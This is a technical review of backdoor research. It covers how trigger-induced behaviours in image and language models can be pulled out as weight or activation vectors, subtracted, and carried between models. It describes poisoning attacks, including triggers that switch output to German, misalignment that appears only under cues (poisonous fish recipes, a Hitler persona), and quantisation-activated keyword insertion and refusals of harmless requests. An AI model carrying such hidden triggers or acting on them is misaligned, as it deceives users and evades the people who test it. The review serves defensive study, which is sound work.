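# Moving Trigger-Induced Behaviours Between Models as Weight or Activation Vectors

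## Triggers, vectors and what it means for a behaviour to transfer

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a link between a trigger and a behaviour. The trigger is a pattern in the input, such as a phrase or a patch of an image. The model produces the behaviour when the trigger appears and works normally otherwise. Researchers try to isolate the triggered behaviour as a vector, a list of numbers that they can add to a model or subtract from it. They derive this vector either from a model's weights, by subtracting one set of weights from another, or from its internal activations. Subtracting the vector may remove a backdoor without retraining the model, and adding it helps researchers check that the vector captures the behaviour. Establishing whether a vector from one model (the source model) has the same effect in another (the target model) is harder. A defender who could reuse one vector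 would not have to derive a new one for every model with the backdoor.

### Planted and accidental triggers

In a standard image example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) trained a detector of US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The detector misread 90.3% of stop signs with the square. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a normally trained detector, so a customer who tested only clean images would have had little reason to reject it. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

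Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, gave an open language model called Pythia a backdoor that switches its output from English to German after a trigger string. In other models, the backdoor produced gibberish instead. German is better for a vector experiment because many large disturbances will make a language model produce gibberish, but few will make it write German. A vector that brings out German is therefore stronger evidence that someone has isolated the behaviour.

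Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can create a trigger by accident, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper builds on emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, goes on to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Diluting the bad examples with harmless ones can remove the misaligned answers to general questions but leave them on questions that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions such as how to make a quick buck. When the same question was about the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers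 were misaligned, as were 8.7% of the replies to a remark about boredom on a fishing trip.

They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code into ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. With an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate reached 22.3% even when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. Such a cue does not cause misalignment by itself. In a related experiment with GPT-4.1, under an educational framing, models trained on insecure code written for teaching purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code gave almost none.

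Dubiński and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that a model picks up incidentally from its data. A planted backdoor usually has one exact trigger and a response that follows nearly every time. This kind is harder to turn into a vector because the response is a broad tendency that shows in a minority of triggered answers, and the limits of the trigger are hard to find. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt a Hitler persona when a formatting cue was present, with a standing instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When the cue was present, the persona later returned in some models even if they were instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. A researcher who needs matched inputs with and without the trigger can easily choose "without" inputs that still trigger the behaviour. The experiments used small supervised runs, which the team calls a toy setting,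 and did not cover reinforcement learning.

### Weights, activations and two kinds of addition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, layer i computes

a_i = φ(W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} is the output of the layer before and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The numbers in W_i and b_i are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The numbers in a_i are the activations, which the network computes afresh each time.

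Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, split the input into tokens, which are pieces of text or small squares of an image. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers, which are small neural networks, process each position separately. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) treats the residual stream as a sum of many directions, each standing for some feature of the input. A large model can have more features than the stream has dimensions, in which case the directions overlap and an edit along one may disturb others.

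Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the addition of vectors to weights that later backdoor work builds on. A task vector τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning. To apply it to a model with weights θ, one computes

θ_new = θ + ατ

where α sets the strength. If θ is the original model and α is 1, the result is simply the fine-tuned model. A negative α moves the model away from the task. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of its outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

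Steering works on activations instead. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with

h' = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The weights do not change. For a backdoor, v is usually the backdoor direction: the mean activation on triggered inputs minus the mean activation on matched untriggered inputs, at one layer. Weight orthogonalisation makes a lasting edit from the same direction, by changing the weight matrices so that they can no longer write along it.

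### What to count and what to test

Three measures recur in this literature. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs with the trigger on which the model gives the backdoor's target output. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model answers correctly again after an intervention. It is needed because a model that answers at random also has a low ASR, so a low ASR alone doesn't show that the model has been repaired. These measures have to be adapted for free text. For the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues counted triggered outputs that switched language as attack successes, and measured clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in English.

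A vector is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour when the trigger is absent. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this on 33 backdoored vision transformers by adding each model's backdoor direction at one layer while the model processed clean images. Adding it to all tokens flipped an average of 93.7% of the images to the target class. Adding it only to the [CLS] token, which the model uses to make its prediction, flipped 67.6%.

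The direction is necessary for the behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour even when the trigger is present. In the same 33 models, weight orthogonalisation cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.8% to 82.0%. Recovered accuracy was 64.7%. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gap to the trigger distorting the image, which makes it harder for any model to classify.

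A vector can pass one of these tests and do poorly on the other. Adding the direction at a single layer, across all tokens, nearly always set the backdoor off, but subtracting it in the same way gave a recovered accuracy of only 53.8%. This gap could arise if the trigger affects the output by several routes, because blocking one would leave the others open. It could also arise from a badly chosen strength, which the team did not tune.

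Neither test establishes specificity, because any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect. The usual check is to compare the vector with a norm-matched random direction, which is a random vector scaled to the same length. Ilharco and colleagues did this for weights, matching the norms layer by layer. They subtracted task vectors from a large CLIP model, which matches images to text descriptions, and its average accuracy on the eight tasks they wanted it to forget fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. With random vectors of matching size, it fell only to 60.9%. Both edits lowered accuracy on a control task from 75.5% to 72.9%, so the amount of general damage cannot explain the difference on the eight tasks.

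*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a related distinction between interventions with a matched control and correlations between a model's internals and its behaviour. One intervention it describes is by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who removed a single direction at every layer of a misaligned model and saw misaligned answers drop from 17% to 0.25%. This is strong evidence that the direction is necessary for the misaligned behaviour. Showing that the effect is specific to that direction also requires removing unrelated directions in the same way and finding that little changes.

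### Four degrees of transfer

The word "transfer" covers claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that a vector computed from one set of inputs works on new inputs to the same model. Karayalçin and colleagues met this standard by computing their directions from training images and measuring the effects on test images. A vector that fails this test has probably captured something specific to the original examples and is not worth trying elsewhere.

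The next kind of target is another fine-tune of the same base model. Transfer is plausible because the two models share most of their training, but it is not guaranteed. Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment directions from models with different fine-tuning data pointed mostly the same way, with cosine similarities above 0.8 (1 means parallel, 0 perpendicular). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a failed transfer between two fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open language model, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate above that value. This one case does not overturn the general similarity, but it means that a high cosine similarity cannot replace testing the intervention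 in the target model.

A harder case is a target model whose backdoor has a different trigger, target output or both. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained an infected CLIP model further on triggered examples only. They took the resulting weight change (a trigger vector) and subtracted it from CLIP models infected through other datasets. One of these had the same trigger and target label as the source model, and another had the same trigger but a different label. The attack success rate ended below 6% in both, for each of the three trigger types they tried. Because the trigger stayed the same in both cases, the result is little evidence of whether the vector would work on a backdoor with a different trigger.

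The most demanding claim is that a behaviour transfers to a model with a different base or width. Ilharco and colleagues define their addition only for models of the same architecture, because it pairs the weights one by one, and a steering vector with 4,096 entries cannot be added to a residual stream with 5,120. Even when the sizes match, the weights may not correspond, because a layer's neurons can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as the next layer's incoming weights are reordered to match. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to represent the same thing in the same place, and a failed transfer means little unless the vector was first translated from one model to the other.

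### The condition and the response

A backdoor has two parts, a condition (the trigger is present) and a response (the German text, the wrong label). An experiment can move both parts into the target model or only the response, and many claims of transfer depend on which it moved.

Steering with a constant vector moves only the response. The researcher adds αv to every input, with or without the trigger, so nothing in the operation depends on the trigger. A weight edit is different. If it changes a matrix W by ΔW, the layer's output on activation h becomes

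(W + αΔW)h = Wh + α(ΔW h)

and the added term depends on the input through h. In the simplest case ΔW is the product of two vectors, v uᵀ, and the added term is α(u·h)v. The model then writes the response v in proportion to how well the input matches u. If u matches the trigger, the edit contains a detector as well as a response. Steering amounts to replacing the match u·h with the constant 1.

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) shows both parts appearing together. It defines a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored fine-tuned model minus the weights of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. Adding more of this vector to the clean model sharply raised the attack success rate on triggered images, while accuracy on clean images held steady. At full strength, this result is true by construction, because adding the whole difference to the clean weights gives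 the backdoored weights. Showing that the vector transfers requires adding it to a model that was not used in the subtraction.

An activation direction from an early layer may represent the trigger rather than the response. In that case, adding it to the infected model produces the response through the link between trigger and response that the model already has. The results of Karayalçin and colleagues fit this reading for fixed image patches, where adding the direction across all tokens worked best in the earliest layers. A clean target model has no such link, so the same vector could do nothing there, even with a perfect translation between the two models.

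To find out what has moved, one needs a clean target model and test inputs both with and without the trigger.

| Behaviour without the trigger | Behaviour with the trigger | What the vector carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Frequent | Condition and response |
| Frequent | Frequent | Response alone |
| Rare | Rare | Neither, or α was too small |

Inputs containing a near miss of the trigger make the test stricter. Souly and colleagues used strings that looked similar to the real trigger and measured how often the model stayed in English, which they call near-trigger accuracy. A vector that transfers a loose trigger detector would pass on ordinary clean inputs but fail on these.

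Removing a behaviour calls for the same care, because an edit can either cut the link between trigger and response or remove the response altogether. Karayalçin and colleagues raise the possibility that subtracting the backdoor direction in late layers stops the model from ever predicting the target class. ASR would then fall to zero, but every image that belongs to that class would be mislabelled. With 100 classes of equal size, this would lower average clean accuracy by at most one percentage point, so accuracy on the target class has to be reported separately.

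## Extracting a weight vector for a triggered behaviour

Subtracting one model's weights from another's gives a vector that contains every difference between the two models, including those unrelated to the trigger, so the main decision is which model to subtract. The best choice is a clean model that is otherwise identical to the backdoored one, but a defender who has downloaded a suspicious model rarely has one.

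### Subtracting a clean twin

The backdoor vector of Pawlak and colleagues is

v = θ_b − θ_clean

where θ_b stands for the weights of the backdoored fine-tune and θ_clean for those of its clean twin. The base model θ_0 is often easier to get, because its developer has published it. Subtracting that instead gives the ordinary task vector of the backdoored model, which is a sum of two parts:

θ_b − θ_0 = (θ_clean − θ_0) + (θ_b − θ_clean)

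The first bracket is the benign task and the second is the backdoor.

The consequence is easy to see in a model with only two weights. Suppose the first weight governs the benign task and the second governs the backdoor. The base model is at (0, 0), the clean fine-tune at (1, 0) and the backdoored fine-tune at (1.1, 0.8). The backdoor vector is (0.1, 0.8), and the task vector is (1.1, 0.8). The task vector points more towards the benign task (cosine similarity 0.81) than towards the backdoor vector (0.68). Subtracting all of it from the backdoored model returns the weights to (0, 0), which removes the backdoor and everything useful that fine-tuning added. A smaller α does not help, because it shrinks both weights in the same proportion.

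The backdoor vector includes the 0.1 because poisoning usually disturbs the benign task a little. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this disturbance on BackdoorBench, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. Small image classifiers with a BadNets patch backdoor were 2.06 percentage points less accurate on clean images than their counterparts without the backdoor. A backdoor vector therefore carries the side effects of poisoning as well as the link between trigger and response.

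Xu and colleagues train a clean twin with the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and random seed as the poisoned model, but replace the poisoned examples with the unmodified originals. They point out that sharing a seed fixes the order of the data but not the resulting model.

The differences between training runs can be large. Pawlak and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only 0.56 between task vectors for the same task, sorting the small images in CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. If two such vectors have equal length, the difference between them is about 94% as long as either one. Subtracting a poorly matched twin could therefore give a long vector even if neither model had a backdoor. Much of that extra length may not affect behaviour, since both models do the task well, but it distorts any comparison with a random vector of the same length.

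Averaging over several pairs of models should reduce this noise. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models, each pair from one base model under identical settings. One model in each pair was trained on poisoned data and the other on clean data, so that subtraction would cancel what both had learned about the task. They then combined the differences from several datasets and attacks, either by taking the mean or by extracting the main directions along which they vary. Suppressing the parts of a backdoored model's weight update that aligned with the combined vector cut ASR from nearly 100% to below 10%, while reducing clean performance by less than 3%. The combined vector describes what the simulated backdoors have in common, so it may miss features specific to one trigger.

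For repairing the source model itself, the backdoor vector has little use, since a defender who has the clean twin can simply deploy that.

### Training further on triggered examples

Abdelraheem and colleagues start from the backdoored model alone. In their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic), the defender collects a small "forget set" of triggered images, each paired with the backdoor's target label, and fine-tunes the backdoored model on it. With θ_(b+t) for the resulting weights, the trigger vector is

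τ_t = θ_(b+t) − θ_b

and the defender subtracts it from the model as it was before this extra training:

θ̂_clean = θ_b − ατ_t

To remove a backdoor, the defender first trains it further in a copy of the model. The defender uses this copy only to find which way the weights move as the backdoor gets stronger, then discards the copy.

In the two-weight example, suppose the extra training moves the backdoored model from (1.1, 0.8) to (1.1, 1.2). The trigger vector is then (0, 0.4), which points in nearly the same direction as the backdoor vector (cosine similarity 0.99) but is only half as long. Its length depends on how long the defender trained and at what learning rate, not on how far the original poisoning moved the weights. Subtracting the vector once gives (1.1, 0.4), which leaves half the backdoor in place. Setting α = 2 gives (1.1, 0), and α = 3 overshoots to (1.1, −0.4). Even α = 2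 does not recover the clean twin at (1, 0), because the extra training did not change the first weight.

The defender therefore has to search for α by measuring ASR and clean accuracy on validation data across a range of values. Abdelraheem and colleagues used a grid search, and α did not have to be exactly optimal. For one of their attacks, they also tried values 10% below and 10% above the optimum. At the lower value, ASR stayed at or below 0.11% on all three datasets, and clean accuracy differed by at most 0.67 points between the two values.

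The example assumes that training on triggered images changes only the second weight. If training had ended at (1.3, 1.2), the trigger vector would be (0.2, 0.4), and removing the backdoor with α = 2 would also lower the first weight from 1.1 to 0.7. This is why the choice of images in the forget set matters. Abdelraheem and colleagues got the best trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy with triggered images only. Mixing in clean images made the trade-off worse on every dataset, and adding more triggered images brought no clear improvement.

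A forget set containing only triggered images has its own weakness, because every image has the same label. A model can fit such data by strengthening the link between trigger and label, or by predicting that label more often for any input. If it does the second, subtracting the resulting vector would make the model avoid that label even on clean images. Abdelraheem and colleagues report clean accuracy averaged over all classes, which cannot rule this out.

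### Why subtraction can spare clean behaviour

Nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that a vector computed from triggered images leaves clean images alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave the required property a name, weight disentanglement. A model has it if each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs that belong to its own task. Formally, for task vectors τ_1, …, τ_T with separate sets of inputs D_1, …, D_T,

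f(x; θ_0 + Σ α_t τ_t) = Σ g_t(x; α_t τ_t) + g_0(x)

where f(x; θ) is the output of the model with weights θ on input x. Each g_t is zero for inputs outside D_t, and g_0 is zero for inputs inside any of the sets.

Real models satisfy this only approximately, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the deviation. For two tasks the disentanglement error is

ξ(α_1, α_2) = Σ_{t=1,2} E_{x∼μ_t} [ dist( f(x; θ_0 + α_t τ_t), f(x; θ_0 + α_1 τ_1 + α_2 τ_2) ) ]

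Here E_{x∼μ_t} is the average over inputs from task t, and dist is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. For each task, the formula measures how often adding the other task's vector changes the prediction. The result lies between 0 and 2.

For a backdoor, the two tasks are classifying clean images, with vector τ_c, and classifying triggered images, with vector τ_t (scaled to the right length). The backdoored model is θ_0 + τ_c + τ_t, so subtracting τ_t leaves θ_0 + τ_c. If the error is low at α_c = α_t = 1, this subtraction does not change the predicted class for nearly all clean images.

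The property gives a weaker guarantee for triggered images. In a perfectly disentangled model, τ_c has no effect on them, so after τ_t is removed they get the same labels the base model would give. On SUN397, a dataset with 397 types of scene, the base CLIP model labels 61% of images correctly, compared with about 74% after fine-tuning. Perfect disentanglement would therefore limit recovered accuracy to about 61%. Abdelraheem and colleagues measured clean accuracy and ASR but not recovered accuracy, so we don't know how well their repaired models classify images that still carry the trigger.

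Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that error in CLIP was low near the base weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1, which is a reason to distrust a repair that needs a very large α. The property also depends on pre-training. Adding the task vectors of eight image datasets to a pre-trained CLIP model raised its average accuracy on them from 48.4% to 71.4%. Starting from randomly initialised weights, the same procedure produced a model that scored 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%, although fine-tuning on one dataset at a time reached 48.5%. Success on CLIP is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on a small classifier trained from scratch.

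How a model is fine-tuned also affects how well its weight vectors isolate one behaviour from others. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a linear approximation of CLIP around its base weights and then subtracted the resulting task vectors. Average accuracy on the tasks to forget fell to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on a control task was about 61% with both methods. TBAR uses ordinary fine-tuning on the forget set, but a defender can choose the method for that step even without control over how the attacker trained the model.

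*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that disentanglement describes a good outcome but doesn't explain what causes it. The paper derives a condition that is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal to one another. Because this condition is hard to enforce, the paper's training method, OrthoReg, encourages orthogonality instead.

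To check the property for backdoors, Abdelraheem and colleagues needed a clean vector as well as a trigger vector. They got the clean vector by taking the whole change from the base model to the backdoored one and subtracting the trigger vector, scaled to the strength that brought ASR to zero. Error maps showed large regions of low error around the centre for all three attacks they tried.

Only part of this check adds new evidence. Where both coefficients are zero, every model in the formula is the base model, so the error is zero by definition. At α_c = α_t = 1, the clean half of the error compares the repaired model with the backdoored one on clean images, which largely repeats the clean-accuracy figures. The triggered half does add evidence, because it can be low only if adding the scaled trigger vector to the original CLIP model, which never had the backdoor, makes that model classify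 triggered images as the target class.

### Results on CLIP

In their main experiment, Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 on three datasets, with 3% of the training images poisoned. The trigger was a small patch of random noise (BadNet), faint noise over the whole image (Blended) or a slight warping of the image (WaNet). The forget set contained 2,000 triggered images. The figures are percentages, averaged over four runs.

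| Dataset | Trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | BadNet | 74.43 | 70.68 | 91.40 | 1.25 |
| SUN397 | Blended | 74.72 | 73.36 | 99.92 | 0.00 |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 74.71 | 73.31 | 99.62 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNet | 88.77 | 85.61 | 99.96 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 88.71 | 85.17 | 99.98 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 88.66 | 87.61 | 99.72 | 0.04 |
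| ImageNet-1K | BadNet | 67.23 | 63.85 | 93.56 | 1.96 |
| ImageNet-1K | Blended | 67.50 | 66.06 | 99.91 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet-1K | WaNet | 67.64 | 65.77 | 99.86 | 0.00 |

Subtraction removed between 97.9% and 100% of the original ASR. The visible patch was the hardest to remove completely, and on SUN397 and ImageNet-1K its remaining ASR varied between runs by more than its average. The team reports an average loss of about 4% of clean accuracy. The average loss across the nine rows above is slightly smaller, at 3%, or 2.3 percentage points.

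That drop in accuracy looks larger when compared with the gain from fine-tuning. On ImageNet-1K with the BadNet patch, fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 59.58% to 67.23%, and the repair removed 3.38 of those 7.65 points, or 44%. On CIFAR-100 with the same trigger, it removed only 12% of the gain. The benign task and the backdoor are separable in these models, but not perfectly, and the repair removes the largest share of the gain where fine-tuning on the benign task had improved accuracy least.

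Some of the loss may be unrelated to removing a backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran eight other defences on clean twins. Seven lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth destroyed the twins. Abdelraheem and colleagues report no such control for TBAR, so it is unclear from their figures how much of the loss comes from removing the backdoor and how much comes from editing the weights at all.

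TBAR also worked on two other kinds of image model. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional version of CLIP, the highest remaining ASR was 5.11%, again for the BadNet patch on SUN397, where clean accuracy fell from 76.99% to 67.48%. On a transformer pre-trained with DINO, which uses images without captions, ASR ended at or below 0.11% and clean accuracy dropped by about five points.

In a larger experiment, Abdelraheem and colleagues compared TBAR with other ways of removing a backdoor. They trained the whole of CLIP on 500,000 image–caption pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned, and used 1,500 triggered pairs as the forget set. The other methods included CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean pairs, and gradient ascent, which uses the same triggered examples as TBAR but changes the weights step by step to increase the model's error on them. Each cell gives clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K,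 then ASR, both in per cent.

| Model | BadNet | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 61.69 / 84.48 | 61.39 / 99.67 | 61.32 / 93.12 |
| CleanCLIP | 51.41 / 4.11 | 51.02 / 0.05 | 51.09 / 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent, known trigger | 59.89 / 7.95 | 59.92 / 0.01 | 58.71 / 0.04 |
| TBAR, known trigger | 59.28 / 0.38 | 60.46 / 0.09 | 60.14 / 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent, reconstructed trigger | 60.41 / 8.30 | 56.92 / 76.40 | 60.22 / 35.67 |
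| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | 60.29 / 0.33 | 55.56 / 0.90 | 56.85 / 0.64 |

CleanCLIP reduced accuracy by about ten points, far more than either method that used triggered examples. With a known trigger, gradient ascent came close to TBAR and slightly beat it in some cases, but it goes wrong more easily. One or two epochs (passes through the forget set) of gradient ascent could match TBAR, but further training often sharply reduced clean accuracy. A model's error on the triggered examples can grow without limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and may change weights that have nothing to do with the backdoor. TBAR instead trains to lower the error, then moves the weights back along a straight line, and the defender can use validation data to check how far to move them.

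### When the trigger is unknown

A defender who does not know the trigger can try to reconstruct it. Abdelraheem and colleagues used the existing method DECREE, which searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model represent different images similarly when stamped on them. A backdoored model usually needs a smaller pattern than a clean one because the backdoor already has this effect. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the pattern's size, measured as the sum of its absolute values, was 22,186 for the clean model, 3,187 for the model with the BadNet patch and 13,896 for the one with WaNet.

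The defender then stamps the pattern on clean images, uses the model's predicted class as the target label, and trains on the resulting pairs to get the trigger vector. The search for α also has to change, because the attack success rate on the reconstructed trigger reached zero while the real trigger still worked. The defender therefore keeps raising α past that point, typically for another ten steps, unless clean accuracy falls below a set limit.

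The last two rows of the table show that TBAR worked much better than gradient ascent with these imperfect triggers, but lost some accuracy. In the Blended case, clean accuracy ended at 90.5% of its starting value, close to the 90% limit. TBAR removed the backdoor less completely on the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, where a reconstructed BadNet trigger left an ASR of 15.28%, compared with 49.32% for gradient ascent.

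Reconstruction failed completely on BadCLIP, an attack whose patch is optimised against CLIP. DECREE does not detect this backdoor, so there was no pattern to train on. With the real trigger, TBAR cut BadCLIP's ASR on ViT-L/14 from 99.97% to 0.14%, so the subtraction did not cause the failure.

For a fifth attack, which adds faint stripes to the image, the reconstructed pattern suggested the wrong target. It made the backdoored model answer "television", but it did the same to the original CLIP model. Abdelraheem and colleagues found the true target, "banana", by comparing the two models' scores for every class and looking for the largest shift. This comparison requires a clean reference model, which a defender who downloaded an unfamiliar model may not have.

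### Rounding as the source of the vector

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, often 8 or 4 bits, by rounding each weight to the nearest value on a grid. Some backdoors stay dormant at full precision and become active only after this rounding. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, treat the rounding itself as a task vector. With W for the full-precision weights and Q(W) for the rounded ones, their method, QVec, computes

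δ = Q(W) − W
W' = W − αδ

and the defender deploys Q(W'), the rounded version of the corrected weights.

In this setting, the unrounded model W already serves as the clean twin. W and Q(W) come from the same training run, so their difference δ contains ordinary rounding error but no noise from a second run. Subtracting δ from Q(W) would only recover W, which the defender would have to round again before use. QVec therefore starts from W and moves in the opposite direction from the rounding.

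For example, on a grid with spacing 1, a weight of 0.6 rounds up to 1, so δ is 0.4. With α = 0.3, the corrected weight is 0.48, which rounds down to 0. A weight of 0.8 moves only to 0.74 and still rounds to 1. If the grid stays the same, the correction changes only the deployed weights whose original values lay near the midpoint between two grid values, and it moves those by a whole grid step. In TBAR, by contrast, every weight can shift by a small amount.

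Yang and colleagues tested QVec on image classifiers and small language models. In one 8-bit test on ResNet-18, an image classifier, ASR fell from 98.24% to 0.14%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.23% to 88.83%. Attacks were harder to remove from 4-bit models. On MobileNetV2, a classifier designed for phones, ASR was still 18.20% for one attack and 14.30% for another when the search for α had to keep 98% of clean accuracy. In one test on ResNet-18, no α met that limit, so the method left the model unchanged.

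One attack made Gemma-2B insert a chosen keyword into 92.9% of its answers after 8-bit quantisation. QVec reduced this to 0.07%, the same rate as the original model. In another attack, on the code model StarCoder-1B, quantisation cut the share of secure code from 49% to 2.7%. QVec raised it to 77%, well above the level before quantisation, so here the subtraction did more than cancel the backdoor.

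Yang and colleagues argue that δ is a structured direction, not just noise. Part of their evidence is that quantisation consistently lowers the attacked model's loss on the backdoor's objective across prompts, which doesn't happen in clean models. But any backdoor that quantisation activates must show this pattern, whatever the geometry of the weights.

Their controls are more informative, but the results are mixed. Adding random Gaussian noise to the weights before rounding removed the inserted keyword as completely as QVec in both 4-bit formats. For an attack that made Gemma-2B refuse harmless requests, noise did better in one of those formats, leaving 3.73% refusals compared with 10.3% for QVec. Noise did worse on the insecure-code attack, where it produced 48.4% secure code in the 8-bit test, compared with 77% for QVec. In a stricter control, the team shuffled the values of δ within each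 layer, which keeps the vector's length but changes its direction. The original vector suppressed the backdoor better than the shuffled one, and it worked best at α of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with about 0.8 for the shuffled vector. The direction clearly matters, but many unrelated disturbances will also weaken a backdoor that depends on exact rounding.

The shift is also spread through the model. When Yang and colleagues corrected only the first, middle or last six of Gemma-2B's 18 layers, the attack weakened in each case as α grew, sharply at around α = 0.4 for the first and middle groups and more gradually for the last.

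The published algorithm picks the α with the lowest ASR among those that preserve clean accuracy. But the method is meant for defenders who have no triggered examples and so cannot measure ASR. They can check only clean accuracy, so their repair may be weaker than the reported figures suggest.

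## Adding and subtracting weight vectors in other models

A weight vector fits only a model with the same architecture as the one it came from. In practice, both models also have to descend from the same pre-trained weights, because otherwise their neurons may be in a different order and the vector would change the wrong ones.

### Why the models need a common starting point

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

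f(x) = v₁ φ(w₁x) + v₂ φ(w₂x)

where φ(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Model A has input weights w = (1, −1) and output weights v = (3, 1), so its first neuron responds to positive inputs and its second to negative ones. Model B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with w = (−1, 1) and v = (1, 3). Both models give f(2) = 6 and f(−2) = 2, and they agree on every other input too.

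Subtracting A's weights from B's gives (−2, 2) for both the input and output weights. This vector is large even though the models behave identically. Halfway between the two models, the input weights are (0, 0) and the network outputs zero for every input.

Suppose that positive inputs are the triggered ones, and that a backdoor raises the output weight of the neuron that responds to them from 3 to 5. This neuron comes first in A, so A's backdoor vector is (2, 0). It comes second in B, so the backdoored version of B has output weights (1, 5). Subtracting A's vector from these gives (−1, 5), which leaves the triggered output f(2) at 10 but changes the clean output f(−2) from 2 to −2. Reordering A's vector to match B's neurons before subtracting it restores B's original output weights, (1, 3).

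Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. A and B don't have it, because the model halfway between them is useless. Fine-tunes of one large pre-trained model usually have it, because their neurons start in the same roles and their weights move only a short way. Pawlak and colleagues list as an assumption that weight vectors combine linearly only within such a connected region, which depends on the model's size and the amount of pre-training.

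However, connectivity on clean inputs does not guarantee stable behaviour on triggered inputs, since the attack success rate can rise sharply along a line where clean accuracy holds steady.

### Translating a vector between pre-trained models

If two models differ only in the order of their neurons, re-basin searches for the reordering that matches them up. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) applies re-basin to task vectors. For each layer, the method searches for the permutation P that maximizes the dot product between P W_A and W_B, where W_A and W_B are the two models' weights.

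Permutations need layers of equal width, and separately trained models may differ by more than the order of their neurons. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared two vision transformers of the same size, pre-trained on different collections of images and captions. Corresponding layers had high centred kernel alignment, a measure that is high when two models represent the same inputs as similar to each other. But the cosine similarity between the raw activations was extremely low, so the models represented the images in much the same way but along different axes.

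Their method, BiCo, starts from how training produces a task vector. For a single linear layer under plain gradient descent,

τ = −Σ_t η_t g_tᵀ x_t

where x_t is the activation entering the layer at step t (written as a row), g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η_t is the learning rate. Each term pairs an input pattern with a change in output, much like the detector u and response v of a simple backdoor edit. Moving the vector to another model therefore takes one map for the input side and another for the output side:

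τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

BiCo estimates R_in from the two models' activations on a small set of calibration inputs, and R_out from their gradients on the same inputs. Each is the orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings the source model's activations or gradients closest to the target's. Neither model needs further training.

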